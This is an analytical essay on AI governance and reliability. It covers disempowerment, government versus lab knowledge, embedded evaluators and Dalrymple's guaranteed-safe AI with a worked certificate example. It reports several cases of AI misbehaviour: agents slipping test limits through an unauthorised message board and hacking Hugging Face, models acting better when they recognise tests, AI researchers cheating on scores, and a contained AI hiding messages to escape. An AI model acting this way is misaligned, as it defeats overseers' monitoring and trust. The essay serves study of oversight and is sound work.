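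Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks giving everyone a personal AI to defend their interests would help a little. But he points out that states and corporations also pursue their own goals, and that they would have AI too and coordinate better than millions of individuals. He would prefer a state designed to protect its citizens' power, so the solution would still depend on politics.

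Whether people would lose control is a separate question from whether they would be worse off, and Dalrymple conflated the two in his warning to the Guardian. Handing decisions to AI is not necessarily bad if the AI is aligned and makes better decisions than people would. Dalrymple himself does not think lasting human control is the right goal.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a well-known reason to think people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, each side gains by specialising in what it gives up least to produce. For example, if a machine and a person can each write contracts or cook meals, and the person gives up fewer contracts to cook a meal than the machine would, both can gain when the person cooks and the machine writes contracts.

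| | Contracts an hour | Meals an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The machine is better at both writing contracts and cooking. But it gives up two contracts for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a contract. If each works ten hours, split evenly between the two tasks, they produce 105 contracts and 75 meals. If the person only cooks, and the machine cooks for two and a half hours and writes contracts for the rest, they produce 150 contracts and the same 75 meals. The machine's owner is better off hiring the person than leaving them idle.

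This guarantees a gain from trade, but it does not guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. The example has only one machine, so its time is scarce. If companies can build as many as they like, competition pushes the price of a machine's time down to what it costs to provide. The person's highest possible hourly wage is then:

machine's hourly cost × (person's output ÷ machine's output)

If a machine costs $2 an hour, a cook can earn at most $2 × 5/10, or $1 an hour, because a machine can cook the same meals for that price. Writing contracts would pay at most 10 cents an hour. If food and housing cost $30 a day, ten hours of cooking would leave the person $20 short. Similarly, horses could still do farm work after the tractor arrived, but that work was often worth less than their feed.

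Wages would fall this far only if machines were cheap, plentiful and able to do everything buyers want. A shortage of chips or electricity would help workers. If it kept the machine's cost at $6 an hour, the cook could earn $3, just enough to live on. People would also keep some well-paid work if buyers insisted on a human priest, nurse or musician. But data centres and factories could raise the cost of living by competing with people for land and energy.

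Even people who earn a decent wage would not keep much influence. If a cook goes on strike, a single machine would need five hours of its ten-hour day to do the cook's work, but 100 machines would need only 0.5% of their combined time. The cook still has a comparative advantage and may still have a job, but nobody needs to worry about the cook going on strike.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. They reject the picture of AI as a competitor and think people's choices about how to deploy it matter most. They expect organisations to stay in charge and people to spend more of their working time supervising AI.

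They also expect the change to take decades. Factory owners needed nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories. Mistakes in hospitals and courts can do so much harm that organisations there still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods. One AI tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

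Events in 2026 support part of this. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways even though they had a better safety record than human drivers, so the state kept control of them despite their better performance. The persuasion experiments also support it, because limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies was enough to remove its advantage.

But a limit like that works only if it applies to everyone. A campaign that slowed its chatbot while its opponent did not would persuade fewer people, so it has a good reason not to. California can impose a rule on every driverless car on its roads, but no government can do the same for every army or AI company in the world. Those armies and companies may each decide how to use AI and still make choices they would all prefer to avoid.

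Slow adoption also does not rule out gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The comparison with electricity is weakest on disempowerment, because electrified factories still needed workers, who could form unions, strike and vote for parties that depended on them.

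Supervision also has limits, because a person can supervise AI only if they can tell good work from bad or rely on someone else who can. This is still possible in most jobs, partly because the models' mistakes are often obvious to an expert. It will get harder as the models' work improves, and a supervisor who approves everything because checking takes too long has formal authority but no real control.

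Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know what comes after the world they describe, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Their essay is a good guide to the next few years if AI keeps needing people to correct it. It gives much less reason to expect that people would stay in charge of the machines Dalrymple was talking about, which would do everything people do, but better.

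## Did governments know less than AI companies about what was coming?

In January 2026, AI companies knew more than any government about their unreleased models and about how much AI was speeding up their own research. Dalrymple was right about that, but he implied a wider gap than existed in Britain. AISI had already tested more than 30 models, some of them before release, and ministers had published its findings in December 2025.

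During 2026, US officials and a few nonprofit researchers were able to see much more of what was happening inside the AI companies. British ministers and MPs saw little more than before, and because AI was improving faster, the same delay in seeing a new model left them further behind.

### Why companies know first

A company can use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Its staff see the early results, while outside testers have often received only the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from a group that tests AI models for deception, argues that this is too late to find some of the most serious risks. A misaligned model could tamper with its successor long before the public can use either. The risk also depends heavily on the company's precautions, such as whether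 it monitors every copy of the model it runs, and nobody can learn about those precautions by testing the model.

Apollo's main example is an incident from July 2026. Several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, described it in a House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), which asked the AI minister what companies had to report about such events. Apollo says the problem arose so early in development that testing the finished model could not have caught it.

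Before a large training run, a company also knows how much computing power it will use and how well its smaller trials went. It can see how many experiments its researchers finish and how much of their work AI does. Outsiders mostly have to infer the pace of progress from released models, so they notice a speed-up only after it has led to a release.

AI companies can pay researchers far more than the civil service can, which makes the gap harder to close. The people best placed to predict the next model are often the ones building it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body, but this compares it only with other governments' teams, and its size doesn't help it test models it doesn't have.

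### What ministers could have known

Ministers had easy access to AISI's findings, so it would be hard to argue that they lacked expert knowledge to draw on. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly welcomed the report when the government released it. He said AISI let officials understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

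But AISI was measuring what models could already do, while Dalrymple was talking about breakthroughs still to come. The government stressed in its press release that the report was "not a prediction about the future" and made no policy recommendations.

The nearest thing to a forecast was the finding that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI had called eight months an upper bound, but the press release said "roughly doubling every eight months", so a minister who read only that would have missed the warning that progress might be faster. Suppose the minister started from one-hour tasks in mid-2025 and projected 18 months ahead, to the end of 2026:

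1 hour × 2^(18/8) ≈ 4.8 hours

In February, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, using only data since late 2024. The same calculation with that doubling time gives about 14 hours. Ministers could therefore have had a much better warning without learning any company's secrets.

Companies and forecasters also misjudged the pace. Dalrymple had underestimated one model after another, even though METR's measurements of those models were public. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor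 of 1.97.

Anthropic was unsure how fast its own research was moving, and it gave the public a more confident answer than it gave METR. An official who read the public version would have been misled more about how uncertain the number was than about the number itself.

How ministers responded to AISI's findings is a separate question. In September 2026, Onwurah was still asking whether the government thought companies' voluntary safety commitments were enough. The government's delay fits Dalrymple's complaint about "sleepwalking" better than his claim that the public sector did not understand what was coming.

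### Early access for the US government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the order says that it creates no licensing requirement. The legal site Just Security argued that imposing one would have required a new law from Congress or authority under an existing law, which the order did not invoke.

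Ten days later, the administration turned to export controls. The Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have no practical way to obey such a ban except to withdraw the model from everyone.

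OpenAI followed on 26 June, when it confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure and did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default".

Critics with quite different politics thought the voluntary scheme had become compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected to "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", but noted that Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

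The episode probably gave US officials better information, whatever its faults as regulation. A company that fears losing a model days after launch has a strong reason to show it to the government before releasing it.

The public learned much less. The administration reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore do not know which tests officials run or whether anyone will publish the results.

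### Britain's access became less secure

In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that there were fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

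Those fears soon looked reasonable. On 25 September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". By then, Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model, according to Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

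On 12 October, Narayan said AISI would keep its early access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). The government repeated this on 3 December, when the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told an MP in a written answer that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards off, which shows that the institute's access to models was still valuable. Events in September showed how easily a company or a foreign government could interrupt that access.

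The MP, David Reed, had asked whether Britain and the US had discussed Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, but Elmore did not say. Testing "prior to deployment" also may not cover a model that a company uses internally but does not release. If AISI gets access only when a company is preparing a launch, a pause that protects the public could leave the government knowing less about the strongest model.

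### Evaluators inside the companies

About six weeks after Dalrymple's interview, at least one independent group, METR, began examining some unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further by giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise days later.

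The companies were more cautious in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. One proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that the information they most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

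On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

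OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo has published some of its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has published some of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

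| Evaluator | What its staff see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with few limits | Its own conclusions, after any redactions Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use, for four months | Its own report, after any redactions, and an account of the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, for six weeks | Results on released models only, after any redactions |

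Under Transluce's terms, the public could still miss a lot. Transluce's staff can study an internal model but cannot publish what they find about it. Their complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also approves which staff take part and can refuse their requests for more access, though Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused.

Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field had no standards for this kind of work yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026),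 Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, because the scheme is an improvement but provides less than OpenAI had offered.

METR has broader access at Anthropic, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to act as a check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Since Gyges wrote in September, METR has suggested that Anthropic would have told readers more by calling its speed-up roughly two than by calling it less than two, according to Brinsa. The criticism is mild, but it shows that METR is willing to question the company in public.

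Gyges also points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR has criticized the company, but it still lacks the protection of bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot dismiss for writing an unwelcome report.

### What MPs could not see

METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration shows how a company can limit what outsiders learn. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In November, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence for those findings. In an earlier exercise with four companies, METR had reported that, apart from stated exceptions, no company's redactions removed anything important to METR's conclusions.

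Much of the difference is probably due to what the evidence is about. Evidence that a model behaves badly may embarrass a company, but evidence about how a model speeds up research could help a rival speed up its own. Outsiders are therefore likely to see less of the second kind, which matters most for predicting how fast AI will improve.

MPs have tried to get more information from AI companies. In September, a parliamentary committee summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing on AI safety, according to Koopman's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report.

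On 4 December, Anthropic refused to share the missing material. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it was too commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White did not say whether AISI had seen the material.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that protecting a secret from competitors is no reason to keep it from a committee that would not publish it. His argument is strong because Anthropic has already trusted METR's staff with the same material. Committees can leak, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting MPs read the report without keeping a copy.

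### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

People who move between government and AI companies can narrow or widen the gap in knowledge between them. Matt Clifford, ARIA's founding chair, had designed the UK's AI strategy and advised the Prime Minister on AI. In 2026 he took a job managing international affairs at Anthropic and at first intended to keep his ARIA post.

Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" in her letter of 4 September. ARIA spends public money on research, much of it involving AI, and she asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, even by accident. She also asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement.

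Clifford resigned as chair three days later. He said he wanted to ensure that his new role "doesn't become a distraction from Aria's incredible work", according to Times Higher Education. He agreed to a request from Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. Onwurah thought he was right to go but said important questions remained.

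The concern was reasonable, even though nobody has shown that Clifford shared anything improperly. ARIA's chair does not choose individual research projects, which limits what he would have learned about them, but he held both roles for about two months after Onwurah's letter. The larger loss for the government may be Clifford himself, because he knows how ministers think about AI and Anthropic now benefits from that knowledge.

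### Did the gap shrink?

A government can get the same access to new models every year and still fall further behind if AI improves faster. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for four months before release, and officials get it one month before release. Officials are then three months behind the company, and the faster AI improves, the more progress they miss in those three months.

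If the officials' newest model is three months behind the company's, and the length of task models can complete doubles every seven months, as METR estimated in early 2025, the company's model can handle tasks about 1.35 times as long (2^(3/7)). At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026, it can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(3/3.6)). The three-month delay is only an assumption, but any fixed delay has a similar effect.

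The US government probably narrowed the gap between what it knew and what AI companies knew in 2026, because early access to models and the threat of export controls gave officials much more information than they had in January. Britain's gap probably grew, because AISI ended the year with roughly the access it had at the start, while models improved faster and companies' internal research mattered more.

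The evaluators inside the companies know much more than they used to, but they cannot order a company to do anything, and the officials who can give such orders may see only the redacted reports. Britain could narrow the gap in knowledge if AISI saw new models when companies began using them internally. METR's exercise in early 2026 showed that four leading companies were willing to give an outsider that kind of access.

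## Why would a science of reliable AI come too late?

In 2022, Dalrymple estimated that it would take five to ten years to develop a way to use very capable AI with proof that the results were safe. By July 2026 the work was roughly on schedule, but he thought it needed to be finished already. AI had improved faster than the method for making it safe, and companies had little reason to wait for it.

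AI can speed up some of this work. It is now very good at writing proofs and at fixing faults that a test can score, but it is much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. People still have to decide what to prove.

### What a passed test proves

The science that Dalrymple expected to come too late is one that could show a system was reliable before anyone depended on it.

Engineers already have a science of reliability for bridges. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% a decade. The paper's 17 authors include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Nora Ammann, who now runs Dalrymple's programme.

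AI companies mostly rely on testing. Evaluators ask a model a set of questions and count the unsafe answers, or skilled users try to provoke it into doing something dangerous. These tests can reveal problems but can't rule them out. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Even a very long test gives a fairly weak guarantee. Dalrymple and his co-authors say that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that failed exactly that often would still have a good chance of passing:

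(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

To be 95% sure, the company would need about three million miles without a failure. The result would apply only to similar conditions. Other drivers might become more aggressive as they got used to driverless cars, and the earlier miles would then be weak evidence about the new risk. A capable AI system could also recognise a test and behave better during it, as AISI has seen a few models do.

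In his programme thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple calls for a stronger guarantee, that the probability of harm stays below a limit for every plausible starting condition. There are infinitely many such conditions, so nobody can test them all. The guarantee therefore requires reasoning about all of them at once, using a mathematical description of the system's surroundings.

### World model, specification and verifier

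Dalrymple and his co-authors gave the name Guaranteed Safe AI to a family of approaches that try to do this. Each approach needs three parts, and each part can be weak or strong.

| Part | What it does | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings | A neural network that simulates the world in a way nobody can read | Models of cause and effect that experts have checked in full |
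| Specification | States which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of a group of judges | Precise rules that cover every important kind of harm |
| Verifier | Limits the probability that the AI breaks the specification | Improvised tests | A proof that a simple program can check |

In the formal definition, the specification gives every combination of an AI system and a world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the system injures someone. The verifier calculates that number or sets a limit on it. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range:

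probability of harm, according to the world model ≤ permitted risk

The public should ideally help to choose the permitted risk, as it does indirectly for aircraft and nuclear plants.

The world model can give some probabilities as ranges instead of exact values. For example, it can put a generator's chance of failing in the next hour between zero and 9%. The verifier must then show that the system is safe at every value in that range. Ranges are useful because engineers often know the limits of a risk much better than its exact size.

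"Harm" also needs a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some normal level and a different action would have led to a better one. By this definition, a controller that cuts off a town's electricity harms the town if it could have kept the power on, but not if a fallen tree had already cut the only cable. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that applying the definition to a complicated world model would be a challenge.

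### A certificate for a power grid

Suppose a storm leaves a power grid with three spare generators. Every hour, an AI controller either adds a spare, with probability 10/11, or loses one, with probability 1/11. The grid blacks out if no spares are left, and the emergency ends if there are six.

To limit the probability of a blackout, the verifier needs a danger score, B, that follows three rules:

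1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than B is now.

A supermartingale is a function whose expected value never rises. The ARIA thesis lists certificates of this type among those AI is meant to find. In this example, B can be 1 with no spare generators and fall tenfold with each spare added.

| Spare generators | 0 (blackout) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (emergency over) |
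|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |

With three spares, B is 0.001. Its expected value an hour later is:

(10/11 × 0.0001) + (1/11 × 0.01) = 0.001

B therefore does not rise in expectation, and the same calculation works with one, two, four or five spares.

Now let p be the probability that the emergency ends in a blackout. B equals 1 after a blackout and is positive otherwise, so its expected value at the end must be at least p. But B never rises in expectation, so that value cannot be higher than B was at the start:

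p ≤ expected B at the end ≤ B at the start = 0.001

The probability of a blackout is at most 0.1%, however long the emergency lasts. The exact figure, which can be calculated in a case this simple, is 0.0999%. A real grid has far too many states for an exact calculation, and a person would struggle to find a suitable B. An AI system could search for one, and a simple program could check that B followed the rules, even if nobody understood how the AI had found it.

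The proof's guarantee still holds if the probability of losing a generator is lower than 1/11, but not if it is higher. If the true figure were 1/5, the world model would be wrong and the probability of a blackout would be about 1.5%, 15 times the promised limit, even though the proof contained no error.

The limit also applies to each storm separately. Over 100 such storms, the proof guarantees only that the chance of at least one blackout is at most 10%, so a grid operator would want a much smaller B.

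### Can anyone describe the world well enough?

Many people doubt that a world model could ever be accurate enough. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, raised this doubt with Dalrymple in July 2026, in the episode *Alignment with Awakening*. He said relying on a world model felt like passing his uncertainty "from one place to another".

Dalrymple replied that people often mistake a world model for a simulator. A world model has to support proofs about what is unlikely, such as a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, but it does not have to predict the weather 15 years ahead. He thinks science is already good enough for this at the scale of power grids and factories, because the theories that describe them are fairly simple and have held up for a long time.

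This answer works well for the physical parts of a grid but less well for the people who use it. Dalrymple and his co-authors would have the world model list everything people might do, rather than predict their behaviour, and the verifier would have to show that the system was safe in every case. For a grid controller, the verifier could plausibly check every level of demand that the cables can carry. A chatbot would have to be safe whatever its readers did with its advice, and almost no useful advice would pass that test.

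The paper also argues that an AI can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work, which means accurate models of the world must be possible. But the AI's model might be inside a neural network that nobody can read. A dangerous AI also needs only one plan to succeed, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong.

Another reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down. That helps outsiders to challenge them, but it does not make them true. The paper includes a formula for the cost of getting them wrong. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that it proves safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least:

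(1 − ε)^n

Suppose ε is one in a million and each step lasts a minute. The guarantee holds with a probability of 99.86% over a day, but only 59% over a year. Even over one day, the 0.14% risk from errors in the model exceeds the 0.1% that the certificate allowed for the storm.

Dalrymple and his co-authors therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and watching for signs that its world model is wrong. If a sign appears, a simpler backup controller would take over and bring the system to a safe state. These precautions are sensible, but they make safety depend partly on noticing the error in time, which no proof can guarantee.

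### What the specification leaves out

A system can also meet its specification and still do something terrible. If the grid's specification forbids only total blackouts, a controller could satisfy it by cutting off a hospital whenever supplies ran low. Engineers could add a rule protecting hospitals, but the controller might then cut off people who rely on medical equipment at home. The better an AI system is at finding ways to meet its target, the more likely it is to find one that its designers overlooked.

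The paper suggests some useful ways to reduce this problem. Engineers can often specify what a whole system must do even when they cannot specify each part. For example, nobody can write a precise rule for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but it is much easier to write a rule that a self-driving car must not hit one. AI could also compare two draft specifications and look for situations where they conflict, so people could decide which one they meant.

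The paper argues that most other approaches to AI safety also need someone to state what the AI should do. This is a reason not to dismiss formal guarantees in favour of those approaches, but it does not make the specifications easier to write. A specification is least likely to leave something out when the task is narrow, so Dalrymple's plan limits what people would ask AI to do.

### Checking the output instead of the AI

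The neural networks behind frontier models are so large that nobody can prove much about how they will behave. Dalrymple proposes verifying what the AI produces instead of the AI itself. He told Labenz that his programme would treat unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", keeping it inside a container while people used it.

Inside the container, the AI would write a program or train a small neural network for a single job. It would also write a proof that the result met the specification. People would use the result only after a proof checker had accepted the proof. The checker can be a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough for people to understand completely.

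This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The equations for fluid flow can be extremely hard to solve, but measuring how well a proposed solution fits them is fairly easy. Dalrymple suggested that an AI could design an automated factory for protective masks. People would check that the factory could make masks and could not make drones, without having to verify everything the AI knew about factories.

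An AI that wanted to escape might still hide something in an answer that passed, such as a message engraved in the design of a mask. For the most capable systems, Dalrymple would therefore allow only problems with a single correct answer. Engineers would list perhaps 50 tiebreakers, starting with the smoothest design, then the one with the most uniform curves, until only one design could be best. The AI would have to prove that it had found that design, and it could influence the world only by choosing whether to give the answer or refuse.

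Dalrymple estimated that tasks people could specify this tightly generate about 5 to 12% of GDP. In an economy the size of Britain's, roughly £3 trillion a year, that would be £150 billion to £360 billion. He gave no calculation, so the figure is an informed guess. It applies only to the strictest version of the plan, because ordinary verified software does not have to be the only possible solution that meets its specification.

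The estimate helps explain why he blamed "economic pressure" for the science coming too late. A company that followed the strictest plan would give up at least 88% of the economy to rivals willing to rely on ordinary testing. The ARIA thesis expressed the hope that rivals would agree to wait for a safe method if it took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. This target is harder to meet than 5% of today's GDP if unrestricted AI would make the economy much larger. By July 2026, Dalrymple no longer expected such an agreement.

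Guarantees could become cheaper with time, because a company has to repeat its tests for every new model but could reuse a good specification and the tools for checking proofs. This would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but somebody would first have to pay to develop the tools.

### Five to ten years from 2022

Dalrymple estimated that the method would be finished in five to ten years, between 2027 and 2032. Many people thought at the time that this was far too short. He recalled that Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, expected the work to take 30 to 60 years.

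In July 2026, Dalrymple told Labenz that this now seemed too late. He said the method "would need to have been ready now" to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. It was still mostly theory. A document of several hundred pages on the mathematics for large world models was due in September. The programme had started writing software for storing and checking very large proofs, and Dalrymple expected the first useful modelling tools at the end of 2027.

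Even with the tools, people would still have to build the world models. Dalrymple thought that many thousands of scientists, or even hundreds of thousands, might have to work with AI to check a model of the scientific understanding of the Earth before people could trust it. Nobody has begun to organise anything on that scale.

The schedule was risky from the start. Dalrymple forecast that machines could do most valuable tasks within five years, by January 2031, and that date falls within the period when he expected the method to be ready. The plan could work only if the method was ready early, AI progressed slowly, or governments and companies agreed to wait.

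"Too late" applies to the original aim of containing every dangerous AI system. Tools that arrive in 2027 could still make power grids, hospitals and water supplies much harder to hack. Dalrymple and his co-authors similarly argued in 2024 that partial successes would be useful even if the most ambitious version failed.

### AI that does safety research

AI has helped with the proofs more than with any other part of the plan. In 2024, Dalrymple and his co-authors described formal verification as slow work that only highly trained people could do, and proposed training AI to take over much of it. The problems AI solved in October 2026 are different in kind from a proof about a power grid, but those results make it much less likely that a shortage of people who can write proofs will hold the method back.

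AI can also fix some known faults in other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten of them, including deception, flattery and a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document. Five copies of the model worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and built on one another's results.

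The score for each test was the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that the new training closed. The researchers combined the tests in a way that punished uneven progress. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests but only 5% on a third, its overall score was:

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05)^(1/3) ≈ 32%

An ordinary average would have given 55%. A method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall, so the AI could not succeed by specialising in the easiest test.

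The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the AI had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed ideas, and the best AI method beat the best human idea every time. Starting the AI from a human idea did not improve its results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the people. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and improve it, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. People would probably have done better if they had seen their first results.

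But the fairness of the contest matters less because the AI cost so little. Each copy cost about $4 an hour to run, so five copies working for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the chips used for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. A safety team could afford to let AI try hundreds of methods and have people examine the best ones.

The AI researchers also needed monitoring, which found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some copies secretly used data from the tests, and others resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Those runs were excluded. The monitor that approved each method before training was itself Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the blind spots of the AI it was checking.

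This is strong evidence that AI can speed up safety work when a test can measure success. It is weaker evidence that AI can bring forward the science Dalrymple wanted, because the improved models have been tested but still aren't guaranteed to be reliable. A model that scores well on every known test for deception may still deceive people in a situation nobody thought to test.

### AI that judges safety research

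Someone also has to decide which safety problems to work on, and AI is not yet good at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a test in which models choose between pairs of safety proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, well below the human level.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussing the scores and keeping only the judgements they felt strongly about raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The models were therefore struggling with fairly clear cases, and many real decisions about research are harder.

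With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 might be barely better than guessing or fairly close to the human level. It scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which suggests it is better at choosing between problems than between ways of solving the same one. Newer models did no better in the November rerun, so there was no sign that general progress in AI was closing the gap.

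A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. The objection is reasonable, since a research group might spend weeks on such a choice. Also, nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures whether AI agrees with experts, who may be wrong.

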